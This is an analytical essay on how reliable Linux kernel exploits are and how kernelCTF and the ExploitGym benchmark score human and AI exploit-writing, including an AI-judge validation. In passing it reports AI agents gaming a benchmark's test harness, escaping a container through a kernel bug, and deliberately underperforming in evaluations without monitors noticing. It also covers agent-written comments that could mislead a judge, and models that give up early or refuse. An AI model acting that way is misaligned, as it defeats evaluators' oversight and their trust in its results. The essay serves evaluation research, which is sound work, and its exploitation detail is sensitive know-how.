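Entrants can add a note on how stable their exploit was in their own tests, and the note for Le's exploit of CVE-2025-38617 gave the figure as 100%. In March 2026 a reader posting as wizkernel tried the exploit locally on the kernels of the mitigation target and an older COS target, and it got stuck at an early stage on both. The reader added, in the GitHub thread and in the comments under Calif's write-up, that it crashed the kernel most of the time. This didn't fit the 100% figure or the write-up's description of the exploit as winning its two races "deterministically".

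Le replied that the note was "just for reference" and that he usually copies it from an older file and changes the necessary fields. He said the crashes usually happened on other targets, because he had developed the exploit for the mitigation target and adapted it to the others later. He was "pretty sure" it would succeed 90% to 100% of the time there if the user set one timing value correctly for their own machine, or let the program try a range of values.

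Google's job also influenced the design, because it stops any run that hasn't produced a flag within 60 seconds. Le knew how to make the exploit check whether it had hit the right moment, but the checks made it too slow to finish in time. He instead chose a timing value that was good enough to succeed within a minute on Google's machines, which made the exploit less reliable for other users.

A time limit can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in measured reliability. For example, a hypothetical exploit might have a 10% chance of winning a race on each try and be able to retry harmlessly after losing. If each try takes two seconds, the exploit gets 30 tries in a minute and succeeds in 96% of runs. On a machine half as fast, it gets 15 tries and succeeds in 79%. It would earn the bonus on the first machine and probably miss it on the second. With no time limit, it would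 nearly always succeed on both.

Published kernelCTF exploits are often only as reliable as the rewards require. Le also had little reason to improve the other versions. He had captured an LTS flag too, but another entrant had already won the slot, and he believed that one success in ten was enough for COS.

Le's reply is plausible, but nobody in the thread confirmed the 90% to 100% success rate with a table of runs, and the reader had also reported a problem on the mitigation kernel. The exchange supports, at most, the claim that the exploit can be made reliable on a particular machine. The published file may work much less often on other machines.

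Nebusec's exploit, which made the kernel print the flag to its log, had similar trouble. It captured the flag on Google's live server but at first failed in the reproduction job because it couldn't find the kernel's address. At the reviewer's suggestion, pjwhatforlunch replaced that step with code from kernelXDK, a library to which the kernelCTF team had added its own method for finding the address. The exploit then worked on both the submitter's Intel processor and the AMD processor in Google's job.

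The measured rate in the job was about 10%, against the team's own estimate of 20% to 40% on the live target and on its local machine. The gap may be due to the environment or to chance. If the figure came from one job of ten runs, a true rate of 20% would produce one flag or none 38% of the time, and a true rate of 40% would do so about 5% of the time. The submitter asked whether the rate had to go up, and the thread contains no request for a higher one. Nebusec still won its bounty, so Google may pay for a flag from an exploit that works in only about 10% of runs in Google's own test.

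The way an exploit is packaged can affect whether it passes the job. Shinkurt (2026), in *kernelCTF*, describes an exploit that had succeeded on the live mitigation target but did not reproduce in the job. It passed after its author bundled it with the system library it had originally used and corrected a file path. The kernel and the bug were unchanged. A failure in the job is therefore weaker evidence against an exploit than a success is for it.

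### What makes kernel exploits unreliable

Most of these exploits depend on arranging the kernel's heap, and lolcads (2026) lists five things that make this difficult. The attacker doesn't know the heap's initial state, and randomised defences make it harder to predict. Other programs use the same heap. The system may move the exploit to a different processor. The kernel also postpones some of its work, so it may free memory later than the attacker expects.

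Moving to another processor makes an exploit less reliable because Linux keeps a separate list of free memory slots for each processor. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs where, may move an exploit after it has spent a second arranging one processor's slots. The exploit's next piece of memory then comes from a list it hasn't prepared. The scheduler moves programs more often on a busy machine, so an exploit tested in an otherwise idle virtual machine will tend to seem more reliable than it would be on a working server.

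*Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) is the most thorough study of the problem. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether a bug could be exploited at all, and counted an exploit that worked once in a hundred attempts as a success. Zeng and colleagues studied what raises the success rate. They interviewed four professional exploit developers and seven academic researchers, who had written an average of 24 complete kernel exploits each. They then built exploits for 17 real vulnerabilities and tested them with and without five common stabilization techniques.

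Seven of the 11 specialists wrongly believed that defragmentation helps with every main type of heap bug. This technique fills the scattered free slots so that the kernel has to start a fresh block, whose layout is easier to predict. In the experiments, it helped only with bugs that read or write past the end of an object. With use-after-frees and double-frees (where the kernel frees the same memory twice), it could make the exploit less reliable. Eight of the 11 had never heard of CPU pinning, which keeps a program on one processor.

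Zeng and colleagues also developed a new technique for use-after-frees and double-frees, which raised reliability by 14.87% on average. Combined with existing techniques, it raised reliability by an average of 135.53%, and the resulting exploits were 67.86% more reliable than versions written by professionals. These must be relative increases, since no success rate can rise by 135 percentage points. With a 135.53% improvement, an exploit that had worked 30% of the time would work about 71% of the time. Relative averages can make a method look more effective than it is, because a rise from 2% to 10% counts as a 400% improvement even though the exploit still fails 90% of the time.

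The measurements in *K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues) are far more precise than a short job could provide. The study's code repository includes a test command that runs the exploits for one vulnerability 5,000 times on virtual machines with two processors and 2 GB of memory. With 5,000 runs, a measured success rate near 90% is accurate to within about one percentage point. The test takes four to six days on a computer with 48 processor cores, so testing all 17 vulnerabilities on one such machine would take between two and three and a half months. Google could hardly run so long a test on each submission, but it could do more than ten runs.

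Later researchers have continued to raise success rates. The abstract of *Pspray*, a 2023 paper on a timing-based attack, gives the average success rate of kernel heap exploits as 56.1%. In 2024 a team at Graz University of Technology presented the SLUBStick technique. Security Boulevard's *Novel SLUBStick Linux Exploit Gives Attackers Full System Control* (2024) reports a 99% success rate for it, but that figure covers only the step of turning a limited heap bug into the ability to read and write any kernel memory.

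A complete exploit has several steps, and their success rates multiply. If four steps each work 95% of the time, the exploit works 81% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to work 97.4% of the time. Le's exploit already had to win two races to get its first strong foothold in kernel memory, so he kept that foothold and looked for later steps that could not fail, even where a shorter route existed.

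*Heap Localization* (Lee, Roh and colleagues, 2026) describes how kernel developers keep adding defences that lower exploits' success rates, while attackers develop more sophisticated techniques to keep those rates high. The paper also presents an attack technique of its own, which uses the behaviour of the processor's cache to work out where objects are in the heap. Because defences and attacks both keep changing, a success rate measured against one year's defences may be out of date by the next year.

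### One chance or many machines

How much reliability matters to an attacker depends on what a failure costs. Let *p* again be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt gives the attacker away, for instance because an administrator investigates the crash. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success before discovery is

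p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Reliability | No failure is noticed | 10% of failures are noticed | Half are noticed | Every failure is noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 56% | 100% | 93% | 72% | 56% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In the first column, reliability affects only how long the attack takes. The exploit only needs to work eventually, and a single flag is good evidence that it can. A criminal with ordinary accounts on thousands of poorly monitored machines is roughly in this position, and can easily make the extra attempts needed by an exploit that works 5% of the time.

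In the last column, the attacker has one chance, as a spy might on a single well-guarded server. A crash there may lose the attacker both the account and the exploit, and reveal the bug. *Pspray*'s abstract also describes stealth as an attacker's most vital consideration, because failed attempts leave information behind. The server's owner can learn very little about this threat from a flag alone, because the exploit that captured it could belong in any row.

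Most real attacks lie between the two, and the table shows that even modest monitoring can make a large difference there. If defenders notice one failure in ten, an exploit that works on 5% of attempts succeeds in about a third of attacks, whereas without monitoring it would always succeed eventually. The same monitoring hardly affects an exploit that works on 90% of attempts, because it rarely causes a crash that anyone could notice.

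A low success rate is still a poor reason to leave a bug unpatched. The rate measures one exploit on one kind of machine, and someone else may write a better exploit for the same bug. Zeng and colleagues warn that overworked developers may postpone fixing bugs that seem too unreliable to exploit, which gives skilled attackers time to use them. They improved considerably on professionals' exploits without needing any new bugs, which suggests how quickly reliability estimates can change. An attacker who knows exactly which machine to expect can also tune an exploit to it in private, with as many resets as needed.

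## Tying the flag to the intended vulnerability

An exploit can capture the flag in every run without using the intended bug. Capturing the flag shows that the protection around it failed, but somebody has to examine the exploit to learn which bug caused the failure.

Counting only flags captured through the intended vulnerability makes a large difference to scores. In ExploitGym's main experiment, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags across all types of target, but Wang and colleagues credit it with only 120 successes. It got the other 90 flags without using the bug in the task.

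### Other routes to the flag

| Route | Countermeasure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A different kernel bug | Review of the run; a repeat on a kernel without the intended bug | The exploit combines several bugs |
| A copied public exploit | Restricted network access; recent bugs | The model remembers the exploit from its training data |
| A configuration error, such as a flag disk that any user can read | Trials beforehand with programs that should fail | None of the trial programs happens to reveal the error |
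| An old flag | A new flag for each instance | A contestant passes on a flag that is still valid |
| A leak outside the target VM | Isolated scoring systems; restricted network access; review of the run | A shared service has an unknown hole |

Kernel tasks are especially open to exploits that use an unintended bug, because an old kernel contains many bugs that developers have since fixed, and anyone can read the fixes. If a task uses a kernel from early 2024, for example, an exploit can use any bug that was in the code then but was fixed later. A published exploit for one task's bug may even work on another task's kernel after some changes.

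To stop agents from looking up solutions, Wang and colleagues send the agents' network traffic through a proxy that blocks nearly everything. The agents can install Ubuntu and Python packages and fetch the tools for building V8, but they can't search the web. A model may still have learned about a bug in training, which a designer can make less likely by choosing recent bugs. In the ExploitGym run where GPT-5.4 made V8 start the catflag helper, for example, the bug report dated from October 2025, after the model's training data ended.

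An agent may also attack the scoring system instead of the target. R&D World reports on a UC Berkeley project about agents that exploit a benchmark's test harness, the software that runs the tasks and records the results. Protecting the flag also does not contain the agent. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes agents in an internal evaluation using a public Linux kernel bug to escape the container of a shared service.

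### How Google identifies the bug

kernelCTF entrants choose their own bug, so there is no intended one to miss. Google still has to know which bug it was, because the reward depends on whether it is a 0-day and whether somebody has already used it on the same target.

If the bug has a patch, the entrant names the patch commit, which is the change to the kernel's source code that fixed the bug. The commit has a unique identifier and shows which lines changed. Google also asks for the commit that introduced the mistake, and wants entrants to distinguish the code that triggers the bug from the code that exploits it. In its draft style guide, Google suggests comments that link each step in the code to the matching part of the write-up. A reviewer can then compare the triggering code with the patched lines to check that both involve the same mistake.

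An unpatched bug has no patch commit, so at first Google has only the flag and a hash of the exploit archive. The hash stops the entrant from later substituting an exploit for another bug, but it doesn't prove that the archived exploit captured the flag. An entrant could in principle use one exploit and submit the hash of another. Google gets better evidence later, when the entrant publishes the original archive along with the final exploit and the reproduction job runs the final exploit.

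Under Google's older scheme, entrants at first had to send the flag and the checksum together. Entrants shared a cluster, and some worried that using a 0-day there could leak it to other participants. Vela (2022), in *Roses are red, Violets are blue*, announced that entrants could send the checksum alone, then submit the flag and the exploit up to a week after the patch reached the mainline kernel. Google also wanted the original exploit and expected it to work without major changes.

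This protected the entrant's secret, but until the flag arrived, Google knew only that the entrant had a file with a certain checksum. kernelCTF gives each entrant a separate virtual machine, which is probably why Google can ask for the flag and the hash together again.

Vela's post also required entrants with a 1-day to link to the patch. Google would publish the patches for all submissions with a valid flag, so other researchers could see which bugs had already been submitted. Researchers did risk submitting duplicates. Three of the nine submissions in the preceding three months concerned bugs that were public by then, and Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, had found all three first.

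Google pays once per vulnerability and target, so it needs a rule for deciding when two exploits use the same vulnerability. If one patch commit fixes several vulnerabilities, Google assumes they have the same root cause and treats later submissions for that target as duplicates. If developers fix one vulnerability in two commits, for example one in mainline and one in a stable tree, Google still counts it as one.

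For example, once a researcher exploits a bug on the LTS target, nobody can earn another reward with that bug on LTS, even after Google moves to a newer kernel. Anyone, including the same researcher, can still use it on the mitigation target or on COS. Google makes an exception for new exploitation techniques, which it pays for even if the bug is old.

The rule about patches is easy to apply but crude. Developers sometimes update a whole component of a stable kernel in one commit, which may fix several unrelated bugs. Google would count them all as one vulnerability and would not pay the second entrant. A benchmark using the same rule could credit an agent with exploiting the intended bug when the agent had used a different one fixed by the same commit.

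Google also has to connect a 0-day with the person who found it. A kernel patch normally credits the finder in a "Reported-By" line, and Google asks entrants to use the same email address there and on the submission form. If the patch has no such line, Google accepts only the first 0-day submission for that patch. If several people reported the bug, Google may split the bonus.

Human review can answer other questions that the flag can't. The older cluster allowed user namespaces, so a flag couldn't show whether the exploit needed them. Google's staff checked each exploit by hand before paying the bonus for exploits that didn't need user namespaces.

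### The AI judge in ExploitGym

The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested together captured 575 flags in the main experiment. Reading that many runs closely would take people a long time, so the researchers used AI agents as judges.

A judge agent receives the full transcript of the run, the exploit files, the description of the bug and the trigger input. It can search through the files in several steps before deciding whether the tested agent used the intended bug or took a shortcut, such as an easier bug or a known public exploit. The listed inputs do not include the patch, which would show where the bug is.

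Wang and colleagues gave the same instructions to two judges, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. To validate the judges, the researchers sampled 59 runs that had captured a flag, covering different agents and all three types of target. Two of the researchers independently labelled each run by whether the exploit reached and triggered the intended faulty code, then settled their disagreements. They dropped one run because both were unsure about it, and labelled 30 of the remaining 58 "yes" and 28 "no".

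The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label on all 58 runs and the Claude judge on 56. Since two judges who guessed would also agree about half the time, the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the Claude judge, this is (0.966 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.93. Perfect agreement gives 1.

The Claude judge's only two errors were accepting exploits that had used an unrelated bug. It therefore wrongly accepted 7% of the 28 "no" runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The GPT-5.5 judge made no errors, but its true rate of wrongly accepting unintended exploits could still be as high as about 10%.

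The validation also leaves two gaps. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 58 runs were on kernel tasks. Kernel tasks make up about a tenth of all successes, so a proportional sample would have had only about six. The human labels covered only whether the exploit used the intended bug, not whether the agent had copied the exploit. A run that copied a public exploit for the intended bug would get a "yes", although the researchers count copying as a shortcut. If a model remembers an exploit from training, the transcript may contain no sign of it.

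In the main experiment, the researchers accepted a verdict if both judges agreed and asked human reviewers to settle the rest. The judges assessed 313 runs, which equals the total number of flags that the five models outside Anthropic's own experiments captured. They agreed on 294 (93.9%), and people decided the other 19. In those 19 cases, neither judge was noticeably more lenient, and the human decisions were also fairly evenly split.

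Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert, because both judges read the same transcript and could make the same mistake. They were never both wrong on the same run in the validation sample, which is reassuring, but the sample was small.

The tested agent's words could also mislead a judge that reads them. PentesterLab (2026) criticises EthiBench, a benchmark for AI security testers, for putting the agent's untrusted report directly into the judge's instructions. ExploitGym's judge reads a transcript and code that the tested agent wrote, so a code comment falsely claiming that the exploit triggers the intended bug might influence it. Wang and colleagues report no case of this. A judge that ran the exploit and monitored what the kernel did would rely less on the agent's account.

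### Flags captured and successes

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

These figures cover all 898 tasks. Over a third of the flags, 206 out of 575, did not count as successes. (For GPT-5.5 the paper prints 56.7%, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1%, so one of its figures is slightly off.)

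Wang and colleagues split the successes by type of target but not the flags, and a September 2026 copy of their paper still has no such split, so readers cannot work out how often an agent got a kernel flag through the wrong bug. GPT-5.5 had 22 kernel successes, and any number of its 90 other flags could have come from kernel tasks, so it captured between 22 and 112 kernel flags. For Claude Mythos Preview, the range is 12 to 81.

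The experiments with Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers ran jointly with Anthropic, used only the Claude judge, so no second judge could catch the kind of error it had made in the validation. If the Claude judge wrongly accepted 7% of unintended exploits and never rejected a genuine one, Mythos Preview's 69 rejected flags would imply about 74 unintended exploits in total, and its 157 successes would fall to about 152. At the top of the uncertainty range, a 24% error rate, they would fall to about 135. That is still more than GPT-5.5's 120, so this kind of error alone is unlikely to have put Mythos Preview ahead. The difference in checks between the two leading models is still a weakness, particularly because Mythos Preview's only judge came from the same company as the model.

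The researchers read some of the transcripts and found two ways agents ended up with a different bug. Usually, the agent was studying the intended bug when it noticed a more useful one nearby, such as one in similar code with weaker input checks. More rarely, it decided that the intended bug was impossible to exploit and looked for a new one. Some agents did this by reading the source code, and a few ran a fuzzer.

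### Repeating the exploit without the bug

A designer could also test whether an exploit depends on the intended bug by running it on a kernel that is identical except that the bug is fixed. If the exploit still captures the flag, it doesn't need the bug. Every ExploitGym task comes with a patch, so Wang and colleagues could have built such kernels, but they don't describe such a test.

If the exploit fails on the fixed kernel, the designer has to repeat the attempt to rule out bad luck. An exploit that works half the time and doesn't need the bug would have only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failed attempts are fairly convincing. For an exploit that works 5% of the time, similar confidence would take 59 failed attempts.

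An exploit may also fail because the patch moved other kernel code to different addresses. The designer can avoid this by changing the faulty instructions in place, without moving anything else, and can check the result by confirming that a known exploit for a different bug still works on the patched kernel.

This test and the judge can disagree. An agent might build its exploit on top of the trigger input and later switch to another bug without removing the old code. The exploit would still trigger the intended bug, which was the criterion for a "yes" in the human labels, but it would also capture the flag on the fixed kernel, showing that the intended bug was not needed. The test result can also be misleading if the patch was incomplete and the exploit gets around it. A person would then have to look at the code.

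Neither method determines whether an exploit that needs several flaws should count. With KASLR on, some of ExploitGym's agents used a processor side channel to find the kernel's address, and Wang and colleagues present this as a successful bypass. That seems right, because the side channel only helped the agents exploit the kernel bug. The answer is less clear if the intended bug reveals an address and a second kernel bug provides all the control. A designer should decide in advance whether the intended bug has to be the main part of the exploit or only contribute to it.

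### Whether an unintended route should count

Wang and colleagues use successes as their main score but also consider unintended captures an important sign of capability. They prefer successes for two reasons. First, real software has many flaws, some much easier to exploit than the intended one, and an agent may already know about the flaws in an old version. Second, testing agents on the same bug allows a controlled comparison and addresses how dangerous a particular flaw is, which defenders often want to know.

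The second reason is convincing for anyone who wants to know about a particular bug. If ten agents attack the same kernel and three get the flag through a different flaw, those three flags are not evidence of how serious the intended flaw is. A maintainer who thought they were might rush out the wrong patch.

Counting flags can also exaggerate how varied an agent's skills are. If 50 tasks used old kernels that all contained the same well-known bug, an agent that could exploit that one bug could capture 50 flags and look as capable as one that had exploited 50 different bugs. The researchers don't report how many different bugs lay behind GPT-5.5's 90 unintended flags or Mythos Preview's 69, so it is unclear how much this happened in ExploitGym.

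However, for someone who wants to know what an attacker could do to a machine, flags captured through unintended bugs are real break-ins, because a criminal has no reason to stick to an assigned bug. Discarding these flags also means that, if the intended bug is impossible to exploit, an agent that finds and exploits another one scores zero, the same as an agent that gives up. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the research centre behind ExploitGym, calls the gap between flags and successes one of the most striking findings and describes it as "autonomous security reasoning in the wild".

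That description fits the agents that found a new bug by reading source code or running a fuzzer, but it fits much less well if an agent remembered a published flaw in an old kernel. The total count of unintended flags includes both kinds, and the only evidence of how common each was comes from the transcripts that the researchers read by hand.

The choice of score also affects how the models compare. Mythos Preview has 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but 31% more successes. GLM-5.1 has more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 (11 to 9) but fewer successes (4 to 7), though such small numbers can easily change from one run to the next.

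A benchmark can report both scores with little extra work, since the flag check and the judge already produce them. Publishing the type of target and the bug the agent used for each flag would help more. Readers could then count kernel flags separately, see how many different bugs an agent had exploited, and tell a newly found flaw from one with a published exploit.

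## AI agents on kernelCTF-style tasks: methods and results

Wang and colleagues report successes separately for each type of target. In the main experiment, with KASLR off and user namespaces available, GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 kernel tasks (11.4%) and Claude Mythos Preview solved 12 (6.2%). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved one each. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 solved none.

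The results date from May 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger models. The scores also depend on how the researchers turned a contest for people into a test for AI agents.

### From contest entry to benchmark task

Each kernelCTF bug in the benchmark came with a complete exploit. The researchers worked with an AI agent to reduce the exploit to a minimal input that triggers the bug. They based each bug's description on the entrant's write-up, leaving out the exploitation details.

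Each bug report from syzbot, Google's fuzzing service, already included a short C program that triggers the bug, so the researchers did not need to cut down an exploit and only added the crash log. They took only serious memory errors and data races (where two parts of the kernel use the same data at once without coordinating) on ordinary PC processors. They merged reports of the same bug and checked that each program worked on the matching kernel.

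The two kinds of task therefore start from different information. A kernelCTF description derives from the work of someone who understood the bug well enough to exploit it. A syzbot report shows where the kernel detected a problem, which may be far from the bug itself.

The agent gets the kernel's source code, build settings and compiled kernel, and has one two-hour session per task. KernelCTF entrants have to find or choose a bug themselves, but they can drop one that looks hopeless and pick another. They can also take weeks, search the web and use their own tools. The agent is spared the work of finding and triggering a bug, but it can't switch to another, and Wang and colleagues gave it no specialised tools for analysing vulnerabilities.

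No human score exists to compare with GPT-5.5's 11.4%, because kernelCTF's public library contains only bugs that someone exploited, and nobody counts the ones that entrants gave up on. A fair comparison would require experts to attempt a random sample of the 193 tasks with the same information and two-hour limit.

The models also worked under slightly different conditions. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the results, that all models received identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Nobody has measured whether the file helped. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, and two of the five people who wrote its account also worked on ExploitGym.

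### How much harder the kernel was

Because the benchmark has far more userspace tasks than kernel or V8 tasks, success rates are easier to compare than counts.

| Model | Kernel (193 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Userspace (520 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6.2% | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
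| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The three best models did about as well on V8 as on userspace programs. The kernel was much harder for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 did only slightly worse there than on the other targets. These results only partly support the pronounced gradient that Wang and colleagues describe, in which userspace programs are the easiest, V8 is substantially harder and the kernel is hardest.

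The researchers also call kernel success an especially important signal of advanced capability. GPT-5.4 solved 53 other tasks but only one in the kernel, which fits that view. One reason they give is that a different kernel version or build setting can drastically change how the kernel behaves, so an exploit has to suit one particular build and an agent can't get far by repeating a standard method.

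GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, but GPT-5.5's lead is less certain than it looks. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many they both solved, and Wang and colleagues report that overlap only for the whole benchmark. If GPT-5.5 solved all 12 of Mythos Preview's tasks and ten more, two equally good agents would produce a result this one-sided in only about one in 500 experiments. If the models solved none of the same kernel tasks, equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large in about one in eight.

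Without the overlap figures, it is also unclear how many different kernel tasks the seven models solved in total. The number is between 22 and 36, so at least 157 tasks were not solved by any agent in two hours.

### Tasks that may be impossible

Some of those tasks may have no solution. A bug can crash the kernel without giving an attacker any useful control, for example if the kernel reads a few bytes past the end of an object and never reveals them. Someone has exploited every kernelCTF bug in the benchmark, but the syzbot bugs may never have been exploited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be due to unexploitable bugs.

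The meaning of GPT-5.5's 11.4% success rate depends on how many of the 193 tasks were possible to solve. If half were impossible, the model would have solved about 23% of the rest. Nobody knows the true share, and the paper gives only the combined number of kernel tasks from the two sources.

Agents succeeded more often on V8 bugs that people had reported than on those found by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which suggests that the source of a bug matters. The researchers say this is because people tend to report more severe bugs with a clearer impact, whereas many crashes found by fuzzers are shallow. Agents would probably also do better on kernelCTF tasks than on syzbot tasks. Separate scores for the two would show whether this is true, and would give readers a kernel score based only on bugs with known exploits.

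A task with a known exploit may still be unsolvable, because the benchmark's setup may differ from Google's. The designer can check by running the original exploit in the benchmark's VM. For syzbot tasks with no exploit to run, an expert could at least separate the bugs that look exploitable from those that don't.

### Agents that refuse or give up

Agents can also fail because they stop trying. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved 7 in all, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. The researchers read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that the bug could not be exploited. They say they set Opus 4.7's reasoning effort below the maximum because of its early stopping.

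Giving up early is sensible if the bug really is impossible to exploit. But many of these bugs were exploitable. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 157 and 120 tasks, including 91 that both solved, and the other models added four more:

157 + 120 − 91 + 4 = 190

Agents showed within two hours that at least 190 of the 898 tasks were solvable, and Opus 4.7 solved seven of them. Its score is weak evidence of what it could have done if it had kept working.

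Cheng and colleagues describe a variant of ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark with 16 flags, in which the test software sends extra messages that encourage a model to continue if it stops too early and warn it when it is close to its limit. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs in the standard variant, and on 21 with both variants combined. The messages may have helped, but the combined figure covers six runs per bug instead of three, so the extra attempts could explain the gain.

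Refusals had little effect on ExploitGym's main scores. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 declined 23. If GPT-5.4 had attempted those 36 and solved them at the same rate as its other tasks, it would have gained about two successes.

There were few refusals, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their usual cyber filters for this research. These filters run alongside a model and block dangerous requests or answers. Some refusals remained because switching off the filters does not remove the tendency to refuse that a model learned in training.

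With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The filters blocked it before it ran any commands in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it only explored the environment. The model's score therefore depends on whether the test measures its ability (120) or what an ordinary customer could get from it (zero).

Future models might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Evaluators therefore can't always recognise a deliberate failure from the model's written reasoning. However, OpenAI found this behaviour largely in tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is not evidence that Astra deliberately underperforms unprompted.

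### What six hours added

In the two-hour experiment, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of all tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. To see whether more time would help, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours. They left out the other models because of the cost.

The agents solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs and 239 when the longer runs are included. Opus 4.6 levelled off at roughly 15 successes, so Mythos Preview must have solved nearly all of the additional 49. Some of those successes may be due more to luck than to the extra time, because an agent that fails a task can solve it on a second try of the same length.

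All these figures cover the whole benchmark, and the researchers don't give a separate kernel total for the six-hour runs. They also didn't extend the runs of GPT-5.5, which had the best kernel score. Its 22 successes came from two-hour runs, and it is unknown how many more it could have reached with longer ones.

### Newer models

In June 2026 OpenAI tested three newer models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), all three improved strongly with more reasoning effort, but the announcement's text includes no separate kernel score.

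Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives an ExploitGym score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The second figure equals 233 of 898 tasks, but in the original paper Wang and colleagues report only 120 successes for GPT-5.5 (13.4%), or 210 if every captured flag counts. A longer time limit could explain the difference, since OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models with both two-hour and six-hour limits. The scoring may also have differed.

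The discrepancy affects how large the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber appears. GPT-5.5-Cyber's score is about three times the 13.4% that the paper reports for GPT-5.5, but only about one and a half times the 25.95% published alongside its own score. The second comparison is more likely to be fair, because those two scores probably come from the same kind of test.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help.

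The rating is the company's own judgement of a level of ability, so readers can't compare it with GPT-5.5's 22 of 193, which is a success rate on a fixed set of kernel bugs.

An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware. The testers give the model an objective they can verify, but they don't plant a bug or prepare a route. The model has to work out for itself what to attack, so its position is closer to a kernelCTF entrant's than it is in ExploitGym.

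Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular divides the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were only partly right, since Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones. Neither model solved any in the group with the highest predicted difficulty. Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It gives no separate figure for kernels.

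That conclusion may be compatible with OpenAI's claim about well-defended systems, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and a system with several defences on may still fall short of what Irregular calls fully hardened. None of these newer results is a score on ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks, so they can't update the May figures. But they make it unlikely that 11.4% is still the best an AI model could achieve.

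### Tests that stop before the flag

Other researchers have tested agents on kernelCTF bugs without asking for a flag. K-Repro, the system in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), starts from the patch for a known bug and must produce an input that triggers the bug. The best earlier tool for this task used fuzzing aimed at a chosen part of the code, without a language model.

K-Repro succeeded on more than half of 100 kernelCTF bugs under various setups. It also succeeded more than half the time on bugs reported after the language model's training cutoff, so memory of published solutions can't explain the whole result.

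An agent in ExploitGym starts with the trigger input that K-Repro has to create, and must then gain control of the kernel and escape the sandbox. Because the tasks differ, K-Repro's success rate of above 50% is compatible with the 11.4% in ExploitGym. An attacker who starts with only a patch has to do both tasks, and will succeed less often than either figure suggests.

The tools also differ. K-Repro's agent can browse the code, manage virtual machines and examine a running kernel with GDB, a standard debugger, while ExploitGym supplies no debugger. Kernel crashes reveal very little without one, so a debugger may help a lot. Adding one to ExploitGym might raise the scores without any change in the model.

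The February 2026 session log with the old flag in a comment comes from a flag-based test, but it covers only one session. The log's title labels the session a failure, although the agent could start from a published exploit for the same bug on a different kernel. Adapting an exploit should be easier than writing one from scratch, so the failure illustrates how closely exploits depend on one kernel build. However, even an agent that succeeds half the time could easily fail a single session.

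### What evaluators should report

A result such as "22 of 193" leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare two agents. Evaluators should also describe the target and its defences, give flags and successes separately for each type of target, and report attempts, time, cost and reliability.

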